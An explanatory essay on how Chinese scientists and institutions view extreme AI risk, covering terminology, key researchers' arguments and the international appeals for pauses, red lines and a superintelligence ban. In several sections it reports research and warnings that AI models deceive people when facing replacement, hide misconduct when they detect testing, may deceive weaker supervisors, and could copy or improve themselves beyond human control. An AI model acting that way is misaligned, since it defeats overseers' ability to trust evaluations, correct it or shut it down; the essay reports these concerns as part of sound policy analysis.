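# Chinese and American Views of AI Risk, and Chinese Researchers in International Calls for Restraint

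## The people, institutions and terms in the debate

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and scientists in both countries have warned that it could lead to catastrophe. Since 2023, several of China's most senior AI researchers, mainly at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, have signed international appeals that cite the risk of human extinction and call for governments to limit the most advanced systems. The Chinese government promotes AI as a source of national strength, but it also discusses the dangers more often than it used to.

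At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

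### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most mental tasks, so a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow companies to build AGI. Some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI systems improve AI systems, in which case superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

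Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Extreme risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Fraud, biased algorithms and faked videos are not extreme risks, however much damage they do.

Speakers do not always keep to these meanings. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are already hard to control, though out of context the remark would sound like a description of runaway machines. At the time, he was most concerned about fraud using faked media. The remark appears in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on the speeches and papers of three Chinese scientists.

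Recent American usage is a larger source of confusion. The White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. The phrase is the Trump administration's preferred name for the whole technology, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "SI" must not act autonomously in major military actions, he meant military AI in general. Trump also said that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A summit report that contains the word is therefore poor evidence that the two men discussed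 what the scientists fear.

### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint is any deliberate limit on developing more capable AI. It comes in at least four forms, and a person can favour one and reject the rest.

A pause stops work for a fixed time. In March 2023, for example, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

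A slower pace means that work continues at a limited speed, for instance under a rule that capability may rise no faster than safety. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed something close to this called the "AI-45° Law", under which progress should follow the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. Read strictly, the law means a developer whose safety work is weak would have to wait, but Zhou does not present it that way. He said in TIME's *Zhou Bowen* (2026), "Safety is not a brake on AI innovation."

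A conditional ban forbids a technology until certain conditions hold. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

A red line is a specific capability or behaviour that no developer may create or allow, such as an AI system copying itself without human approval.

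Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, signed the 2023 letter for a pause, but his signature is not much evidence of his views beyond the letter's text. In a 2025 interview he argued that one should not dull a spear for fear of its sharpness but build stronger shields, meaning faster work on defences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no sign in the interview that he had withdrawn his earlier support for a pause.

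### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish AI safety, which means preventing accidents and runaway behaviour, from AI security, which means defending against attackers and deliberate abuse. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). In official use, it also covers political security, meaning the stability of Communist Party rule.

The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and the title of one official document has been translated both ways. In 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, a set of rules for companies that offer chatbots and similar services. Its own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements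 for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET's translator explains in a note that the document mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, with less on deliberate abuse or sabotage.

"Basic Safety Requirements" is a Chinese AI policy document that names more than thirty risks. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, are familiar anywhere, while others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. An American who sees only the title in a list of policies could easily mistake the document for a set of rules against runaway AI. A later draft turned the rules into a national standard. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* describes the standard's main aim as stopping AI from generating content the Chinese Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography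 to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

The word "security" misleads in the opposite direction. It suggests a text about hackers and censorship, and a reader who stopped there would never learn that an early draft of the 2024 rules listed AI deception and the production of biological weapons among its long-term risks. (The first draft of the national standard left long-term risks out.)

In a 2025 analysis for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, Alex Colville challenged a hopeful reading of a pledge that 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, had signed in December 2024. The pledge's Chinese title uses the word *anquan*, which the English version translates as "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had seen in the pledge a surprising consensus between Chinese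 and American developers on safeguards against catastrophe. In response, Colville pointed to the final national standard, which the authorities released in March 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standard, and Colville concluded that it is probably a fair guide to what the pledge means.

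He also tested the result on three Chinese chatbots by asking them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted official ones.

This is good evidence that Chinese regulators put political stability first when they write about *anquan*, but it is weaker evidence about the companies. A firm that must pass the regulator's tests before launching a model has a strong reason to help write them, and its engineers may still worry about loss of control. The harms and measures a text names are a better guide to its meaning than the word *anquan*, but some texts give little detail. For example, a 2024 meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the English wording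 of the newsletter *AI Safety in China #20*, and that phrase alone fits either reading.

### The Chinese institutions

Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing under the Ministry of Education, leads Chinese academic work on AI together with Peking University. Li Luming became its president in December 2023. Andrew Yao is dean of two of its computer science centres, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI. Zhang Ya-Qin leads its Institute for AI Industry Research, which works with companies, and Xue Lan directs its Institute for AI International Governance. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy brings in former diplomats and military officers.

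The Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's national research academy and answers directly to the State Council, the country's cabinet. Hou Jianguo became its president in 2020. The academy runs more than a hundred research institutes and elects scientists as academicians, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Bo. Academicians can advise the state on science policy, according to the encyclopedia article *Chinese Academy of Sciences*. The academy's main AI centre is its Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi's group researches AI ethics. Xu Bo was the institute's president in 2021, according to *Bo Xu*, a profile the University of Science and Technology of China posted that year.

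The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a state-backed non-profit laboratory, founded in 2018, that built some of China's first large language models. Despite its name, it is not part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang Tiejun was its chairman and Wang Zhongyuan its president in January 2026, when the news site Huanqiu (环球网) published *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势*, a report on the academy's yearly forecast.

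Shanghai AI Laboratory plays a similar role in Shanghai. *Shanghai AI Lab*, a profile by the German China-studies institute MERICS, counts it among the "New R&D Institutes", a newer class of research body with looser rules than the old state institutes. The laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Zhou Bowen, a former IBM scientist, took charge in July 2024. TC260, the committee behind the *anquan* rules, has had a working group on frontier AI risks since March 2026, and Zhou chairs it, according to TIME.

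The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and a company must register a model with it before a public launch. The encyclopedia article *Cyberspace Administration of China* explains that the administration, a state body, and the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one institution with two names. Zhuang Rongwen was appointed to lead it in 2018, when he was also a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, according to Beijing Review's *New Cyberspace Affairs Head* (2018). He was still in charge in June 2026, according to Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026).

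The institutions whose scientists warn of extinction also help write rules on political content. CSET's translation of the 2024 rules for chatbots lists Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the drafters.

Chinese scientists' ties to the state affect how much readers can trust their public statements. Prudent scientists seldom contradict the Party line. But experts have considerable room to speak where the leadership has not settled on a view, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* treats what they choose to say as some indication of what they think. The essay also argues against dismissing their statements as a show for foreigners, because most of the remarks it collects were made in Chinese, many to audiences in China, with no publicity in English.

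### The people

Chinese names put the family name first. Andrew Yao, who uses an English given name, is the exception here.

- Andrew Yao (姚期智), computer scientist at Tsinghua and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field.
- Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), Tsinghua professor and former president of the internet company Baidu.
- Xue Lan (薛澜), scholar of public policy and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua.
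- Zeng Yi (曾毅), AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI.
- Fu Ying (傅莹), former vice foreign minister, who founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.
- Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal and chair of an international scientific report on AI safety.
- Stuart Russell, professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and founder of a centre there for AI compatible with human interests.
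- Geoffrey Hinton, professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and winner of both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize.

### Main events, March 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published its letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).
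- March 2024: the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing, proposed red lines.
- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies signed the pledge on AI *anquan*.
- February 2025: Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's answer to the AI safety institutes of other countries.
- July 2025: IDAIS met in Shanghai, and a day later China announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
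- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence.
- July 2026: Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on the channel for AI incidents.
- November 2026: at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance reported.

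Scientists had been issuing appeals for more than three years when Trump and Xi reached their agreements in autumn 2026. The timing alone does not show whether the scientists contributed to those agreements. Answering that question requires knowing whether Chinese and Americans see the risk differently, whether the Chinese signatories have influence in China, and what the joint work of Chinese and Western experts has achieved.

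## Why some leading Chinese scientists want limits on superintelligence

The Chinese scientists who want limits on superintelligence argue that no one can yet show how to make a system far more capable than people and keep it from harming them, and that there might be no way to correct a failure. None of them claims to know that such a system would be hostile. Zeng Yi concludes that developers should stop short of superintelligence for now, while Zhou Bowen concludes that safety research should keep pace with capability.

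### Zeng Yi's case against building it now

Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023. The text of his briefing, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (Zeng, 2023), describes the AI of the day as tools that process information without understanding it. He argued that a chatbot that writes "I think" misleads people because the model contains no "I". He concluded that people must make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and that AI should never directly decide to end a human life.

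He then told the Council that AI could cause human extinction in both the short term and the long term. In the short term, he said, AI can exploit human weaknesses, and people have found no way to protect themselves. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect people, and doing so may take decades.

A system with no reason to protect people might still leave them alone, so the long-term argument needs another step. Zeng supplied it in a March 2024 interview, saying that a superintelligence "will see humans as humans see ants". People seldom hate ants, but they build roads over their nests. The comparison explains how indifference alone could be fatal, but it is not evidence that a machine would be indifferent, which would depend on the goals it acquired in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants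 an international halt to superintelligence, includes the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), its collection of encouraging Chinese statements.

Zeng gave a fuller version in a conversation with Peng Fei, a commentator for *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. The newspaper published it on 9 January 2026 as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). Peng objected that societies have adapted to every earlier technological revolution and ended up better off, and asked why this one should be different.

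Zeng answered that superintelligence would be unlike any earlier tool, because it might think for itself and surpass human intelligence. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. It would also learn from the internet, which holds a vast record of people behaving badly. He cited research in which some existing models deceived people when they faced replacement, and some hid misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. He asked what people should expect from superintelligence if less capable systems already do this.

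It matters a great deal whether this answers Peng. Societies learned to live with steam engines and electricity largely by having accidents and then fixing the causes. That works only as long as people survive the accidents and can still change the machine. Zeng accepts a version of this approach for familiar problems such as leaks of private data and false information, where developers can attack their own model, repair it and test it again. For superintelligence, he wants safety in place beforehand. He called safety its "first principle" (第一性原理), like a gene that nobody can delete, and said that developers must not lower safeguards out of fear that they will weaken the model.

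In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* published English excerpts, including Zeng's conclusion that developers would do better to "slow down a bit" and make safety solid first. This is milder than the appeal for a conditional ban that he signed in October 2025. Peng had also presented that appeal mildly, as a call to "put off" (暂缓) work on superintelligence.

Zeng used firmer words than those in the *People's Daily* text when he spoke by video on 29 April 2026 to a panel in Washington that Senator Bernie Sanders had convened on AI's "existential threat". Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) described the event as rare. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng described the signatories' view that "we should stop superintelligence", because nobody has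 scientific evidence that it can be kept safe or a practical way to do so.

Zeng's definition of superintelligence is also unusual. In *People's Daily* he described it as close to a living being, with its own consciousness, and AGI as a tool with broad uses. This lets him welcome AGI and oppose superintelligence. But his argument about slightly wrong goals does not depend on consciousness. An unconscious machine could outperform people at everything and still pursue goals that harm them, so a company could not rebut this argument by showing that its system was unconscious.

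### Zeng's plan for a superintelligence that cares about people

Zeng doubts that outside control alone could keep a superintelligence in check, so he wants one that would choose to treat people well. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) first explain why they expect present alignment methods to fail. Alignment means making an AI system act on human intentions and values. Companies pursue it largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. The method needs raters who can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody could do that reliably for a system far beyond human understanding.

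Some researchers hope that a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, and GPT-4 still recovered much of its ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a stronger model may learn to deceive its weaker supervisor, and that a superintelligence may have no reason to keep accepting supervision.

Their alternative combines external oversight with a kind of moral upbringing. For the oversight, automated tests would check for gaps between the system's values and human ones, and researchers would examine the system's internal workings to find the cause. People would set red lines and make the final decision.

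In this upbringing, the system would first acquire a sense of self, which includes knowing what it can do and how its actions affect others. It would then learn to distinguish itself from others, work out what they think, and finally share their feelings. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to develop from this, and the system eventually to help people without being told to. They compare the process to teaching a child and want to begin while AI is still weak enough to control. They keep the outside oversight because a system that understands people well can also manipulate them.

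The most unusual part of the plan is "super co-alignment", the proposal that humans and machines should work out shared values together. Zeng and colleagues propose this because they see no reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under their draft principles, people would show empathy and respect the privacy of AI, AI would keep people safe and accept constraints, and both would respect different kinds of intelligence. They concede that even this approach is not guaranteed to work.

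In Washington, Zeng explained that he asks so much of people because AI is "a mirror". He said his institute in Beijing had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for every one. If people treated animals and each other better, he argued, AI would have better examples to learn from and might become "super altruistic". This probably overstates the role of example, because training by trial and error can also teach a system tricks that no person showed it.

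The plan is at an early stage. Zeng and colleagues report no experiments in the paper and cite only two studies, which they call initial, where AI agents put others first when interests conflicted. Zeng treats a model that lies to avoid replacement as a warning sign, yet his remedy would give the machine a self to preserve. He relies on empathy to keep that self harmless, but nobody has shown how to instil empathy reliably. If people shared the work of shaping values with AI, they would also need a way to tell moral progress from manipulation.

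If anything, this strengthens Zeng's case for waiting, because the best plan he can offer is far from something a company could use.

### Andrew Yao: software without guarantees

Andrew Yao won the 2000 Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, and the Carnegie Endowment describes him as the award's only winner from China. In June 2025, according to a *South China Morning Post* report quoted by MIRI, he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and he urged attention to "existential risks".

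A month later, in an interview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he gave another reason for concern, which is that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A computer scientist can prove that a method for sorting lists will put every possible list in order. No one can prove anything comparable about how a large neural network, which learns from examples, will behave. Its developers test it on many cases and hope it will behave similarly in the rest.

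Yao's two remarks are more worrying together because, without proofs, developers depend on tests, and a model that can deceive people may behave well only while being tested. Better tests would help less than expected, because a more capable model would also be better at recognising them.

He has proposed little in his own name beyond stronger safety governance, and he told Jin that people everywhere could have better lives if governments and companies got it right. In autumn 2023 he signed a joint statement with more specific proposals: an international regulator, mandatory registration and audits of advanced systems, procedures for instant shutdown, and 30 per cent of developers' research budgets for safety. Registration, audits and shutdown procedures would work without a mathematical proof of safety, which fits his diagnosis. But a shutdown procedure would help only if people noticed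 the deception in time to use it.

Yao does not always speak about extinction. At the same Shanghai conference in July 2024, he spoke about data security, which he said AI had made 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). He had already signed the 2023 statement, so his choice of topic is poor evidence that he had changed his mind. The number of times Chinese scientists mention extinction in speeches would reflect their audiences as much as their beliefs.

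### Zhang Ya-Qin: attacks by people with AI

In 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, who used to run a large technology company, said that every technology is like nuclear technology, and that if humankind had a choice, it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Since these elements have been used to treat cancer and power cities as well as to destroy them, this is a strong regret for a technologist to express. But it isn't a proposal, because nobody can undo a discovery.

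In April 2026, Zhang, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others met at the Royal Society in London and signed a statement on the danger of people using AI for cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. They warned that groups outside government with limited technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute.

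This danger does not require superintelligence or a machine with goals of its own, so Zeng's proposed ban would do little about it. Safeguards on existing models and better defences for power grids and hospitals would help more. The London text is also a joint statement, so it may reflect what the group could agree on that weekend more than Zhang's greatest worry.

### Xue Lan: rules that arrive too late

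Xue Lan, who studies public policy, asks whether governments can react in time, while Zeng and Yao ask what a future machine might do. On the Washington panel he said that international efforts were "not enough and not very effective" because the risks are uncertain, technology changes faster than rules (the "pacing problem"), and rivalry between states keeps the leading AI countries from designing safeguards together.

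His preferred remedy is "agile governance", described in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a transcript from the institute he leads. Under this approach, regulators should act quickly and accept that their rules will have gaps, which they can fix later. Governments and companies should look for risks together instead of trying to outmaneuver each other. Officials should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would work, unless the public faces a clear danger. He gives China's chatbot rules as an example of this learning by doing. He told Sanders that the resulting system still "has weaknesses and problems".

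Fixing rules after problems appear is sensible for fake news or apps that are unsafe for children. It is a poor fit for superintelligence, because after a loss of control, regulators could have no chance to fix gaps in the rules. Zeng makes much the same point when he rejects a reactive approach.

In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) published in English, Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and wider effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning and said it had already begun to emerge. He said a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami", so past experience will not be enough and countries must prepare in advance.

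He also warned that AI might begin to improve itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers, and that nobody could then know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided", he said. He said more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause, but when the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement and didn't say whether it could.

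Much of the interview praises Xi Jinping's approach, and Xue said that no other country was as active as China in guiding AI. His warnings can be read as part of that official message, but they are more specific than a slogan about keeping humans in control. A laboratory could break a rule against unsupervised self-improvement, and inspectors might be able to detect the violation.

### Huang Tiejun, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen: danger without a halt

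Other senior scientists accept much of the danger and still want to build. Huang Tiejun has long been hopeful about machines that surpass people. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a "superbrain" and that it might be less narrow-minded than humanity, though "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He has since described the mission of AGI as guarding human civilisation and carrying it into space, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

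In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the risks of AGI. They traced the danger to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine "consciousness". They recommended understanding the systems better, working on alignment and control, and setting common standards for design and training data. The essay finds the paper confused in places. For example, the paper suggests evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

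Huang prefers strengthening defences to making AI less capable, so his approach depends on how good those defences are. He has called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, but doubted that anyone would manage it. His own laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has not produced much safety research. If defences lag even there, his approach amounts in practice to faster development and the hope that defences will catch up.

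Zhang Bo is more pessimistic about control because he sees a trade-off between intelligence and obedience. If people want intelligent machines, he has said, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", since intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. He expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them and has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness.

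Zhang wants people to "restrict and regulate" such machines but does not ask for a halt, and he puts much of his effort into better engineering. He describes today's data-driven systems as a second generation of AI, after the rule-based programs of earlier decades. He says a third generation should combine knowledge with data and be more robust and easier to explain and control. In 2023 he also called for thorough testing during design. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has some commercial interest in the subject, although his concern with unreliable systems fits his decades of research.

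Zhang directly contradicts Zeng on self-awareness. Zeng makes a sense of self the foundation of his plan. Zhang has speculated that fully aligning a language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness, and he thinks this is unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence.

Zhou Bowen is the most confident of the three that safety and capability can advance together. His "AI-45° Law" comes with a three-level research plan, the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". At the lowest level, training makes a system behave roughly as people want. At the middle level, people can step in and correct it more precisely. At the highest, the system reflects on its own actions and keeps improving its understanding of human values. Zhou and his co-authors thought that o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, had already reached part of the highest level.

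Zhou now speaks of moving from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", but his laboratory's results so far are more ordinary. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* observes that the training of SafeWork-R1, a model from this line of work, does not clearly differ from that of other leading models. Researchers have also not yet achieved several of the techniques on the ladder, such as understanding a large model from its internal workings. A developer could follow the whole plan today and still not know whether a superintelligence would be safe.

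### Timing, control and whether to stop

All seven scientists want more work on safety, and none rejects advanced AI altogether. Even Zeng told Sanders, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." He argued that its present design is wrong for society.

These scientists differ on how much time is left. Since 2015, Huang has expected AGI in about 2045, and in 2024 he repeated that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do. Yao said in July 2025 that AGI was coming faster than people had anticipated, and a year later Xue spoke of growing concern that the leading models had already entered a dangerous phase. Progress since 2024 has made Huang's date look late. This matters for his policy because two decades might be enough to build strong shields, but two or three years probably would not be. Zeng told the Security Council that giving a superintelligence reasons to protect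 people could take decades. If Zeng and Yao are both right, superintelligence will arrive before that work is finished unless someone delays it.

The scientists disagree more deeply about control. Xue insists that humanity must retain ultimate control, while Zhang Bo doubts that anyone can keep full control of a truly intelligent machine. Zeng told Sanders that a completely safe AI may be impossible, citing two results from the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

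These results rule out a universal checker that could judge every possible AI program, but they do not stop engineers from proving that a particular program, designed with a proof in mind, will behave in a specified way. Zeng said "maybe" and then "a scientific fact" about the same claim, and "maybe" is more accurate. The argument can rest on Yao's more modest observation that nobody has a guarantee for the systems companies are building, whether or not one is possible in principle.

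They disagree most about what to do in the meantime. Zeng would not build superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe, and Xue would forbid AI to improve itself without people. Yao wants governments to register and audit the most advanced systems. Huang and Zhou would keep building while trying to strengthen the safeguards. For a cautious developer, these policies might look alike for years, since they all involve testing models and repairing faults. The differences would matter once a model was ready before its safeguards were. Zeng would then wait. Zhou's law, read strictly, would require the same, but he has not said who would make a laboratory stop.

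## The international appeals that Chinese researchers have signed

Chinese researchers have signed five open appeals about advanced AI since 2023. The demands range from more attention, at the mildest, to a conditional ban, so signing one appeal is weak evidence that a person would sign another. Chinese signatories are also hard to count because the published lists give employers but not nationality. Readers can identify staff of mainland institutions, but not Chinese researchers who work abroad, unless their careers are well known.

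### A six-month pause (March 2023)

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is the most detailed of the five texts. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance.

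The letter set a minimum of six months for the pause, but it did not make the end of the pause depend on any of this work or include a test that the rules had to pass before training resumed. It also left "more powerful" undefined, so the phrase could mean more computing power, better test scores or something else.

The best-known mainland signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause are Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, whose signature MIRI records. Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race* described other mainland and Hong Kong specialists who thought progress was "too fast". The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but a Chinese share of that total would mean little, because members of the public could sign too and the early list contained fakes. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a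 Pause* (2023) explains that the letter leaked before its launch and that someone "incorrectly and maliciously" added names. The institute then tightened its checks.

Elon Musk signed the call for a pause, but core staff at the leading AI companies did not, and the pause never happened, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

Zeng's team also surveyed other people in China about the letter through an anonymous online questionnaire, which 566 people had answered by 4 April 2023. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, gives the results. About 27 per cent supported the pause, and nearly 6 per cent wanted a wider one that covered all large models. Some 31 per cent opposed a pause, and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. But 91 per cent wanted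 mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model that serves the public, as did 83 per cent of those who opposed the pause.

The respondents were volunteers, most of them users of large models, and a signatory of the letter ran the survey, so the percentages are weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. Still, many respondents who rejected a pause did not oppose regulation, a position that a list of signatures cannot show.

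### One sentence on extinction (May 2023)

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not specify who should act, what they should do or for how long. The organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

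On 31 May 2023, TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese experts among more than 370 names, or less than 1 per cent. They were Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety has published a longer list with at least four more people from mainland organisations:

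- Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute;
- Cai Hengjin, a computer scientist at Wuhan University;
- Qin Hongwei, a research director at the AI company SenseTime;
- Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and has an office in Beijing.

The total depends on who counts as a Chinese researcher. A law professor and two philosophers at universities in Hong Kong signed, but none has a Chinese name. Zhang Hongyi signed as a scientist at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but the list does not include the country where he works. Dawn Song of Berkeley and Diyi Yang of Stanford studied in China before moving to the United States, and they belong in a separate count of Chinese researchers abroad.

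The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, while the signatories from Chinese AI developers held much more junior posts. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment credits the Chinese signatories with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China.

### Red lines by the end of 2026 (September 2025)

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They warn of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of meaningful human control, but do not mention extinction. The organisers left the word out because they expected it to deter former heads of state and many organisations from signing.

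By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed. The organisers feature 65 of them, of whom four (6 per cent) work at mainland Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi, listed as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. This share somewhat overstates Chinese participation, since the organisers chose which names to feature.

More than 90 organisations also signed, four of them from mainland China: Zeng's institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, the model developer also known as Zhipu. The featured signatories from American companies include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, but no chief executive of a leading developer.

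Governments' reactions to the idea were mixed in the week of the launch. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* compares two speeches at the Security Council. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, said AI should stay under human control at all times and urged major powers to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons. Michael Kratsios of the White House said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

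In their published answers to questions, the organisers suggest that a United Nations resolution or a group of ministers could open negotiations by the end of 2026, so the agreement itself would come later than they demand. The opposition Kratsios voiced would make it hard to include the United States, though other countries could open negotiations without it.

### A conditional ban on superintelligence (October 2025)

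The Future of Life Institute released its next appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In one sentence, it demands a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

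Unlike the pause letter, which specified a length but no condition for ending, this ban would last until its conditions were met, and that could be for ever if scientists or the public remained unconvinced. The scientific condition is also hard to meet, because the words "will be done" require scientists to agree both that safe superintelligence is possible and that whoever builds it will build it safely.

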